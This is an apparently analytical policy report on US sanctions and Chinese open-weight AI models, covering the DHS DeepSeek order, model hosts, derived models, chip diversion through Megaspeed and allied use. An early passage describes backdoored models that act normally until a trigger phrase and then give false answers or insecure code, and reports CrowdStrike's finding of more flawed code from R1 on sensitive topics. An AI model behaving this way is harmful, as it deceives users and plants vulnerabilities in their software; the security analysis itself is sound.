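DHS gave five main reasons for the DeepSeek order. Chinese law allows the authorities extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, and DeepSeek's servers are in China. Its service collects personal information when people create accounts and may track users. Employees' questions could reveal sensitive information. Researchers found serious flaws in its iPhone app. Finally, DHS warned that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

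All but the last of these reasons concern the online service or the app, so they do not apply to an agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machine without an internet connection.

Officials have accepted this kind of distinction for an American product. Thubron recalls that the House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 because congressional data might reach cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025, the House announced that it would introduce Copilot with stronger legal and data protections. Microsoft is not subject to Chinese law, but that difference matters much less once no data can reach a product's maker.

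The warning about the models also applies when they run offline. Files in some older formats for weights can run hidden commands when opened. Safer formats that hold only the numbers largely solve that problem, but a hidden behaviour in the weights is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, and then to give a false answer or write insecure code. Someone testing the model without knowing the phrase might never trigger that behaviour.

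There is some evidence that a model can be unsafe in this way without any link to China. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1, run from its published weights, wrote code with severe flaws up to 50 per cent more often when the request mentioned a subject politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not establish that DeepSeek intended this, and it may have been an accidental result of training, but the flaws would pose much the same risk to an agency using the code.

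A faulty model on a machine with no internet connection cannot send files to Beijing, but an employee might copy its insecure code into a program that is connected. Agencies could reduce that risk by reviewing the code and limiting the model's permissions. They should take the same precautions with American models, which also make serious mistakes.

A complete ban is still reasonable for most federal offices, because they have good alternatives and few have the staff to test a model for hidden behaviour. The case for a ban is weaker for a government security laboratory that wants to examine DeepSeek's weights or needs an unrestricted model to analyse an attack, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM 5.2. CISA could grant exceptions for such work on isolated machines. A standing exception in the order would be better, because a laboratory investigating an attack cannot wait for an agency to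 justify its tools in writing.

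## Hosts, copies and derived models after a listing

Most people who use an open-weight model get it from a company other than its developer, one that stores the file, converts it for ordinary computers or rents out access to it. If the US government sanctioned the developer, these companies would largely decide how easy the model was to find and use. An Entity List entry would let them keep offering the model, but an asset freeze would stop their payments to the developer and leave them unsure whether they could still offer it.

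### The companies in between

| Intermediary | Examples | Exposure to US law | What users lose if it withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download platforms | Hugging Face (US), ModelScope (China) | Direct for Hugging Face; indirect for ModelScope | The easiest place to find the file |
| Code sites | GitHub (US), GitCode (China) | Direct for GitHub; slight for GitCode | Programs for running the model, and some copies of weights |
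| Tools for running models at home | Ollama (US) | Direct | Convenient compressed copies |
| Large clouds | Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud | Direct | Access for companies that already buy computing there |
| Specialist sellers of access | Together AI and Groq (US), Nscale (UK) | Direct for the Americans; Nscale mainly through its chips, banks and customers | Cheap access to models too large to run privately |

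Hugging Face is the most important host, with nearly three million models in 2026. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that it also stores datasets and applications, so researchers depend on it for more than weights. The company must comply with American sanctions wherever it keeps its servers.

ModelScope is the main Chinese alternative. It belongs to Alibaba, which updates its Qwen models there as well as on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. A freeze on Moonshot would not bind ModelScope. Alibaba might still worry about secondary sanctions because it could lose foreign investors and customers, but Beijing would probably press it to keep the files up.

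A host's exposure also depends on the model's licence. K3's licence requires hosts with revenue above $20 million to sign an agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot has been in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wants as much as 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. Moonshot has also reportedly signed similar deals with smaller cloud platforms, according to Outlook Business. A freeze would end such deals for American companies.

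Many Qwen models, by contrast, come with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so if Alibaba's assets were frozen, the American companies hosting those models would have no contract to cancel. K3 is easier to sanction than a model its developer gave away because Moonshot has tried to earn money from K3's weights.

### How cautious hosts have been

In July 2019 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-hosting site, restricted users in Iran, Crimea and other territories under American sanctions. Most public code stayed available, but those users lost private storage and paid services. The restrictions on Iran lasted until January 2021, when GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced a Treasury licence to offer all of the company's services there, free and paid. GitHub's chief executive at the time, quoted by MSPoweruser, said the company had spent two years making its case.

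A Treasury licence could let Hugging Face keep serving a frozen developer's files in the same way, but Iranian programmers waited about 18 months for GitHub's licence. GitHub also had a sympathetic argument, since open access to code helped ordinary Iranians and fitted America's stated policy of promoting free information. Officials who had just accused a Chinese lab of theft might be less receptive to a request to keep distributing its files.

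The Treasury had a general licence for many communication tools, but companies still withheld even free services from Iranians because they feared breaking the rules, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021). The Treasury widened the licence in 2022, and GitHub said this would help other platforms extend their services. A general licence for hosting a sanctioned developer's weights would need to name that activity plainly, or cautious lawyers might advise against relying on it.

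Linux, the open-source system that runs most of the world's servers, is a closer parallel because the sanctions concerned particular companies. On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its senior developers, removed about a dozen Russians from the list of maintainers, who are each responsible for part of the code. In a note reproduced by It's FOSS, he cited only "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided "sufficient documentation".

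Another Linux developer, James Bottomley, then explained the legal advice behind the change. According to Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024), employees of companies under a Treasury freeze could not remain on the list of maintainers. The required documentation had to show that a person did not work for such a company.

This put the burden of proof on the people removed, and some of the evidence against them looks weak. The Insider's *I’m Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?* reported that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed the removals. One of the developers The Insider named had an email address at a subsidiary of Sberbank, Russia's sanctioned state bank. Another had an address at mail.ru, a webmail service that anyone can use. The project may have known more about him, but it did not say so publicly.

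Linux kept the code these developers had written. Hugging Face could similarly close a frozen developer's account but leave up copies that other users had uploaded. GitHub warns in its current policy that blocked parties may lose access to its site. That restriction also applies to the party's own use, not to every copy of its work.

Commercial services have often restricted access more than the law requires. After the United States restricted software services to Russia in 2024, companies including Miro, Wix and HubSpot said they would stop serving Russian customers, although The Insider notes that the sanctions did not explicitly require this. For a company with few Russian customers, dropping them all was probably cheaper than checking each one.

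American hosts do not always react this way to an Entity List entry. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025, yet Hugging Face still hosts its models. By May 2026, a version of Zhipu's GLM-5 had 7.9 million downloads there, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Hugging Face would probably also keep hosting models from DeepSeek or Moonshot if Commerce added either company to the Entity List.

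After a freeze, American cloud providers would almost certainly end their agreements with the developer, and Hugging Face would probably close its account. It is harder to predict what would happen to copies in other people's accounts. Hugging Face has some discretion and has not always used it consistently. 404 Media found that it had removed models that made Xi Jinping appear to sing while keeping similar models of Joe Biden. If officials privately asked the company to remove every copy of a sanctioned model, it might well agree without waiting for a court to decide whether it had to.

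### Measuring the spread

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 general-purpose language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. Hugging Face (2026) instead looked across its whole site, and Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted only the downloads each model received within a year of its release. Praas and his colleagues drew on a dataset that Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, compiled from weekly download records between June 2020 and August 2025.

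| Measure | Chinese share | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads of about 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand | Automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly |
| Downloads in the year to spring 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face | Many popular models have no clear home country |
| Downloads in 2025, within a year of release | Over 45% | Praas and colleagues | Leaves out older models still in use |
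| New derived models, February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand | Relies on uploaders to name the base model |
| Text processed by open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% | Lambert and Brand | Covers only the ten most-used open models on one marketplace |

Download counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads a model once and offers it to 10,000 employees adds only one to the count. But Lambert and Brand found that the other available measures moved in the same direction, which makes the existence of a Chinese lead more credible than any single estimate of its size.

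The OpenRouter figure is the closest to a measure of paid use, but it is not a share of the AI market because it leaves out closed models, direct sales by developers and most big corporate contracts. The amount of text processed also differs from revenue, since providers sometimes offer a new model free for a few weeks.

Alibaba accounts for almost all of the Chinese share of derived models. Its Qwen models accounted for 69 per cent of new derived models in February 2026. Sanctions on Alibaba could therefore affect most of this part of the market, while sanctions on Moonshot or DeepSeek would barely affect it.

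Qwen's most quoted figure, 3 billion downloads, covers all platforms, including ModelScope, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). On Hugging Face, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, so its lead over Google there is about fivefold, not sevenfold.

### What would remain of Qwen

Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, according to Fortune (2026). A Hugging Face report from August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from them. If the United States froze Alibaba's assets and Hugging Face removed everything in Qwen's own account, the site would lose only about 0.3 per cent of its Qwen models, even if all 460 originals were hosted there.

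The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) also counted 28,531 conversions to GGUF, a file format that many people use to run compressed models on their own computers. Qwen had published 54 of them, so removing its account would leave the other 28,477. Users were also adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, so in three days they published more models than Alibaba had in the family's history.

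These counts exaggerate how well the family would survive. Many derived models are adapters, small files that store only the changes to a base model and do not work without it. Others are good at one narrow task but are poor substitutes for the original. Most derived models also have few users. The AI Wire reports that 85.6 per cent of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent of all models receive 99.2 per cent of downloads.

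A sudden removal would also break software. Many programs automatically fetch a model from a fixed address on Hugging Face, and some would fail the next time they tried. Their repeated requests are a fairly good sign of this dependence, although they make download counts a poor measure of the number of users. Most programmers could point their software to another copy, provided they noticed the failure and trusted the copy.

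After a listing, users would have several copies and derived models to choose from. The medium-sized model Qwen3-8B has 1,966 further-trained versions, according to a Hugging Face page by the software project hipfire. The Chinese site GitCode hosts a copy of the model with Qwen's original description. Ollama's compressed version, *qwen3:8b*, takes up 5.2 gigabytes, small enough for a cheap memory stick. Ollama recorded 29.9 million downloads of the whole Qwen3 series. As an American company, Ollama might remove its copies too, but it could not recall those already on people's computers.

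If Hugging Face also removed the derived models, the effect would be much greater. Hugging Face could quickly find those whose uploaders named Qwen as the base. But it would be deleting the work of thousands of people who had no dealings with Alibaba, and many of them would upload their models elsewhere.

K3 has far fewer usable copies because it is so large. A user called qtum has published compressed versions, the smallest about a third of the original's size. The *Kimi K3 GGUF* page credits an uncompressed copy held by Unsloth, a company that prepares models for other people to run and train. The K3 licence permits such redistribution. However, the compressed versions predict text noticeably less well, and one produced only about seven word-pieces a second when qtum tested them on a machine with eight high-end Nvidia chips and two terabytes of memory. Deleting Moonshot's account would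 leave K3 available to well-equipped laboratories, but most other users would still need a host willing to run it.

### Old copies and new releases

Sanctions that left existing weights in circulation could still matter if demand for those weights soon fell. Meta's Llama models are a useful comparison because Meta fell behind without any sanctions. In January 2025 Llama models processed 37.4 per cent of the text handled by the leading open models on OpenRouter, a model marketplace. Meta released a disappointing new version in April, and by August it had no model among the marketplace's ten most used.

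Older models were still widely downloaded and adapted. Llama remained the base for 11 per cent of new derived models in February 2026, although Meta had released little in the meantime. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, released in July 2024, still had the highest download total for its size in May 2026. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face's 25 most downloaded models of all types included none released in 2026 and 13 from 2022.

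The difference comes from how people use the models. Someone who pays for a large model to write software can switch to a better one in minutes, and often does. A company that has built a small model into a document-sorting program has little reason to replace it while it still works. Models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion for only 1 per cent. Total downloads are therefore a very poor measure of how widely the most capable models, the ones that worry security officials, have spread.

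Usage shifts quickly among the open models on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's models handled up to 75.6 per cent of OpenRouter's open-model text in June 2025 but only 31.1 per cent by January 2026, even though DeepSeek kept releasing new versions. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, went from nothing to 27.2 per cent within about a month of publishing its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December. If sanctions had stopped DeepSeek from publishing anything after June, it would probably have lost share faster, and many of its users would probably have moved to other Chinese developers' models.

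American developers might gain some of the users a sanctioned developer loses. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B had the most downloads in its size class by May 2026 and was still far ahead of comparable models six months after release. But in almost every month of 2026, a Chinese lab published a larger open model than any American lab did, according to The AI Wire. Sanctions on one developer would mostly redirect demand to others. Sanctions could reduce the supply of leading open models only if they stopped several Chinese labs from publishing at about the same time.

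An old model can also stay dangerous after most people stop using it, because a criminal only needs a model good enough for a particular attack. That attack may stop working as defenders fix the flaws it relies on. Limiting new releases could keep criminals from getting more capable models, but it would not remove the abilities they already have.

### Recognising a derived model

A rule that covers derived models works only if somebody can tell which products contain them. Udinmwen described tracking third-party versions as a major challenge for the federal DeepSeek order.

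Labels are the easiest evidence to check. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but they can leave this out or get it wrong. Honest mistakes are common enough that one user, qtum, warns others that a conversion program can copy an earlier uploader's name and web address into the new file.

An investigator who has both models' weights can compare them. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately from scratch have largely unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so a close match across many layers is strong evidence that one model came from the other. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that the models are unrelated, because very long further training, merging with another model or deliberate disguise can hide the connection. Investigators can also compare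 the lists of word-pieces the models use to divide text, but a shared list proves little on its own because developers often borrow one another's.

Customers of an online service cannot see the model's weights, but they can send it test questions and compare its answers, refusals and odd phrasing with those of known models. This sometimes gives good evidence of which model is running, but a model trained on another's answers shares many of the same traits. The test may therefore confuse a product that runs DeepSeek's weights with one built on an American model that was trained on DeepSeek's output. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, because a company can train it to give any name and models sometimes repeat names from their training data.

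DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which has 4.6 million downloads, shows why the distinction matters. DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama weights further on R1's answers. The original weights are American, the later training data is Chinese, and the official copy is in a Chinese company's account. A law would have to specify which of these facts counted.

The best-known American product built on a Chinese model is Composer, the coding model in Cursor. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes it as a further-trained version of a large Chinese model, and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, has acknowledged building on Moonshot's work. That admission is better evidence than any test of Composer's answers. Regulators would get more reliable results by requiring suppliers to keep records of their base models, with penalties for false statements, than by relying on tests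 to identify them. Tests could then help regulators choose which records to inspect.

### Evading a removal order

If American hosts had to remove a sanctioned developer's models, some users would upload them again under other names. A host can automatically recognise an exact copy of a known file, but not a converted or further-trained version. Those versions need a closer comparison, and a host with nearly three million models to check would miss many of them.

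If such an order covered only exact copies, hosts could enforce it, but nearly all of the Qwen models in the earlier example would stay online. Extending it to every derived model would also affect American developers. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models. Developers of the affected models would have to withdraw them or rebuild them on another base model, even though the sanctioned developer might earn nothing from them.

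The government would do better to concentrate on companies that sell access to large models. They are far fewer than uploaders, they keep records, and few users can run a model like K3 without them. The government could require them to disclose the base model of each product and treat deliberate false labelling as a violation. Hobbyists who share small models would take a lot of effort to pursue and pose much less danger.

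Even limited removals would weaken security. Users who could not find a model on Hugging Face might turn to ModelScope or to a stranger's copy, where a malicious uploader could hide harmful code or altered weights. Without the official file, they would also find it harder to check whether a copy was genuine. Hugging Face could reduce this risk by keeping a public record of the official files' digital fingerprints (short codes that change if anyone alters a file) after removing the files.

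## Shell companies, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing

An Entity List entry covers only the companies it names, so a listed lab could buy chips through an unlisted company. It could also rent chips in another country or use American models through someone else's account. Chinese labs have had reason to do all of this even without being listed, because the general limits on advanced chips and the American companies' terms of service already apply to them.

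### How Megaspeed got its chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes it as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive until 2025, controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to another Singapore company, Swiftdata. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023.

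Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's main customers. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, was set up in July 2023 and signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, reports that Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance on 18 June 2024. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit, which is normal in this business because young cloud companies often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

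C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025. Internal records described in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) show $13.3 billion in contracts over 2024 and 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), that total spans contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it does not measure the chips Megaspeed bought.

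One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests that Apex's deposit covered nearly the full price.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often lawfully rent restricted chips abroad, but rules from 2023 limited shipments of chips that someone else acquired on their behalf. A data centre operator that buys chips for itself and then rents them to Alibaba looks much like one that buys them because Alibaba has paid in advance. The records do not show which description fits Megaspeed. They also do not identify who used the computing power or show that any hardware reached China.

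### From investigation to listing

The Department of Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

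In November 2025, after the ban, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips worth roughly $787 million into Malaysia, according to trade records described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since the ban. The November imports look far too large to be parts and replacements, but they may have come from another seller or from an order that predated the ban.

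Nvidia also gave American officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Commerce will struggle to track the chips from Washington if their manufacturer cannot account for them.

The case became famous in November 2026 because of reports about a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List. Prokerala's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) lists Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia; and Megaspeed's Thai company.

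Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the decision by every legal means. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. By 11 November nobody had reported any charges against the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

The listing came 29 months after Apex's first large payment. It can stop new shipments and make repairs difficult, but it cannot recover the computing customers have already used.

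Bloomberg has also reported that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang (republished by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). This is evidence that restricted chips reach China, but the link to Huang does not prove that these chips came through Megaspeed.

### The accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot

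The unnamed State Department official whom Reuters quoted in 2025 claimed that DeepSeek used shell companies in Southeast Asia to seek advanced chips. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, say they acquired their Nvidia A100 and H800 chips before Washington closed off access to each. They said this before the official made the accusation, so their statement does not answer it.

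Nvidia's sales in Singapore grew from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years. These figures record where customers book their invoices, and Nvidia says most of the goods go elsewhere. People sometimes cite the growth as evidence of smuggling, but it provides very little information about DeepSeek.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. He called this a breach of export rules. Acquiring the servers without a licence probably would have been a breach, but renting time on them might have been lawful that July. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

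In November Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips. They would be useful for experiments or serving customers, but too few to train a model the size of K3 in a reasonable time.

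Moonshot was also reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips from European cloud companies (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). When that report appeared on 6 November, American law did not stop those companies from renting to Moonshot. The rule on data centres abroad followed within two weeks and applies in Europe as well as Asia. That same week, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

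### The 50 per cent affiliates rule

An Entity List entry normally covers a company and its branches in the same country, but not a legally separate foreign subsidiary. A listed lab can set up a new company abroad and buy through it until Commerce finds and lists it too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) tried to prevent this by extending the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies hold a combined stake of at least 50 percent. The Treasury has long applied the same test to asset freezes.

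Suppose Commerce listed two Chinese labs, A and B. With the affiliates rule in force, the restrictions would apply as follows.

| Company | Owned by | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company in Singapore | Lab A, 100% | Yes |
| Data centre in Malaysia | Lab A, 30%; Lab B, 20% | Yes, because the stakes add up to 50% |
| Server buyer in Thailand | The Malaysian data centre, 50% | Yes, because its owner is covered |
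| Joint venture in Indonesia | Lab A, 49% | No, but suppliers must look into it |
| Trading company in Dubai | Lab A's founder personally | No, though shared directors would be a warning sign |
| Server maker in California | Lab A, 100% | No, because the rule covers only foreign companies |

It can look odd that the rule covers the Thai company, in which the labs together have only a 25 per cent interest (half of a half), but not the Indonesian venture. The California case also resembles a real one. The internal records show that Megaspeed bought from Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, which is on the Entity List.

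The rule would put most of the work on suppliers. A company that sold to a covered subsidiary could face a penalty even if it did not know who owned the subsidiary. If it was unsure of the ownership, it would have to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception. The bureau expected the main part of the rule to add only about 170 licence applications a year, although the rule covered an estimated 20,000 companies in China. Many suppliers would presumably have dropped such customers without applying.

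Almost nobody felt the rule's full effect, because it started in late September 2025 with a 60-day temporary licence for some dealings and was suspended for a year on 10 November, before that licence expired. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. On the day the extension took effect, China announced it would keep its own export controls on 16 American entities suspended for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Whether the rule returns probably depends more on the trade talks than on how many shell companies Commerce finds.

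The suspension of the affiliates rule leaves gaps even in the Megaspeed listing. None of the seven entries includes Megaspeed's Australian subsidiary. The rule would cover the subsidiary automatically if Megaspeed owns at least half of it. For now, a supplier may treat the subsidiary as a separate customer, as long as the goods are not on their way to a listed entity.

Even the full rule would not have covered Apex, because its owner, Alibaba, is not on the Entity List. Listing Apex does not restrict Alibaba, which could set up another subsidiary subject only to the ordinary chip controls. An asset freeze on Alibaba would cover every such subsidiary, because the Treasury's version of the rule is still in force.

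### Moving the company abroad

Some Chinese companies have opened offices in Singapore partly to reduce their exposure to the dispute between Washington and Beijing, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". An overseas office does little to help a lab get advanced chips. Under November's rule on rented computing, a customer's status depends on where both it and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing lab counts as Chinese.

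A lab that also moved its parent company would have a better argument that it was no longer Chinese, but it would still have trouble getting chips in Singapore. Morrison Foerster notes that the same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States.

Moving would help more against the Entity List itself. If the founders of a listed lab hired its engineers into a new company that the old one did not own, neither the old company's listing nor the affiliates rule would cover the new one. The committee would have to vote again to list it. Leaving would be hard for the founders, because they might have to give up their contracts, their Chinese investors and perhaps their models. It would be especially hard for a lab like Zhipu, which has money from several city governments.

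### Accounts in other people's names

A lab that wants to distil an American model needs its answers, which it can get through resellers without importing anything. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Anthropic therefore has to look for patterns across many accounts. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of running an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, which would make such patterns harder to see.

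Adding these labs to the Entity List would barely affect their use of American AI models through resellers. American AI companies already refuse to serve the labs, and export rules generally do not treat answers from an online model as a shipment. Listing the resellers would not do much either, because they need accounts and a way to pay for them, not American goods.

Freezing a reseller's assets would work better because an American AI company that then took the reseller's money could owe a penalty even if it had not known who was paying. This would give the company a strong reason to check its customers' identities, but honest customers would also face more checks. The checks would have to be continuous because resellers could return under new names.

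### Cases and penalties

The joint statement on Megaspeed says that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. It also says that Commerce's penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. These figures show that enforcement has increased, but they don't measure how much smuggling gets through. The statement gives no dollar amounts for the penalties, and a few large settlements could explain most of the increase.

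American investigators also depend on other governments. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers, and said in November 2026 that the United States had given it only "limited" help despite repeated requests. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, and that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its restricted chips. An independent audit would be more useful than another count by the companies involved.

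### Which routes matter most

Smuggling is expensive and awkward for a lab that needs a lot of chips in one place. C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At that average size, a lab would need about 560 shipments to assemble $150 million of hardware. The criminal cases suggest that some smugglers work on a much larger scale, but they have to pay middlemen and risk losing the goods. Smuggled chips also come without normal support from Nvidia.

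Renting has been the better route for training because it gives a lab thousands of connected chips without the trouble of moving them. American policy has also had its clearest recent effect on renting. Moonshot gave up the Indonesian deal within days of the new rule, and it will probably have to pay more, wait longer or accept smaller clusters. The rule was about chips, so it affected Moonshot even though the company was not on the Entity List.

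Unlisted subsidiaries weaken a listing the most. Setting up a company can take days, while Commerce needed more than two years to act on Megaspeed. Restoring the affiliates rule would close the easiest version of this workaround, but a lab could still use companies it does not own. As far as the records show, Apex secured its computing with deposits and contracts and did not need to own Megaspeed.

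For a developer that publishes its weights, these routes need to work only until it has trained and released the model.

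## Effects on allied and other third countries

Many people who depend on models released by Chinese labs live outside both China and the United States. If the United States sanctioned one of these labs, a ministry in Singapore or a factory in Bavaria would have to decide whether using the lab's free model was worth the risk of trouble with the U.S. government.

### Who uses Chinese weights, and why

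*Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025) describes SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia, as one of Singapore's two national models under a S$70 million government programme. AI Singapore, the state-funded body that develops SEA-LION, had earlier relied on a Meta model, but in November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the model was trained on another 100 billion tokens of text in the region's languages. AI Singapore contributed regional data and did the testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* reports that the new version is more accurate in those languages and can run on consumer-grade hardware.

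AI Singapore has since used a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the base for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. It has also built versions of SEA-LION on Google's open Gemma models, so it is not tied to Alibaba. Its regional data and tests would be useful with any base model. A freeze on Alibaba would threaten technical help from Alibaba's engineers more than it would threaten the use of models already released.

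Two Japanese AI companies, ABEJA and ELYZA, which is controlled by the telecoms group KDDI, have trained Qwen models further for Japanese. Each got a strong general model for free and spent its own money on adapting it to the local language.

European companies have similar reasons, and they also worry about relying on American suppliers. About a week after the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against foreign access to two Anthropic models, executives from Siemens, Renault, the telecoms company Orange and the software company ChapsVision said at a Paris trade fair that they mixed American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one supplier. Siemens named DeepSeek and Qwen among the models it used, according to *美国对人工智能的限制促使欧洲企业分散风险* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Siemens is also building Qwen into its software for managing products from design to disposal,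 according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026).

Price matters at least as much. Dezernat Zukunft's *Europe's AI strategy* puts the cost of a million tokens in June 2026 at 24 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.60 for Claude Opus 4.8. Huxiu reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent by moving to an older DeepSeek model. Floxy is only one company, and it had a strong incentive to switch. A business that needs the best available model would save less.

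CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* notes that a company using free weights must still find engineers, computers, safety tools and a way to comply with the law, and that Europe struggles to keep such engineers. Many companies therefore turn to a host, such as the French developer Mistral, which offers Zhipu's GLM alongside its own models. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, put politically sensitive questions to GLM through Mistral and counted propaganda or refusals in 64 per cent of the Chinese answers and 47 per cent of the English ones. This would matter far more to a newspaper or a school than to someone sorting invoices.

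Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but this evidently did not stop Mistral or the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify from using its models. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) names Shopify among the businesses using models such as Zhipu's GLM 5.2. These two cases are better evidence of how foreign companies react to a listing than any prediction, although an asset freeze would deter them more.

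### Bans on the app, and what they leave alone

Several of America's allies already restrict DeepSeek's online service. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems within days. The company withdrew its app from South Korean app stores in February while it dealt with the privacy regulator's objections, and restored it in April. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal because it sent users' data to China.

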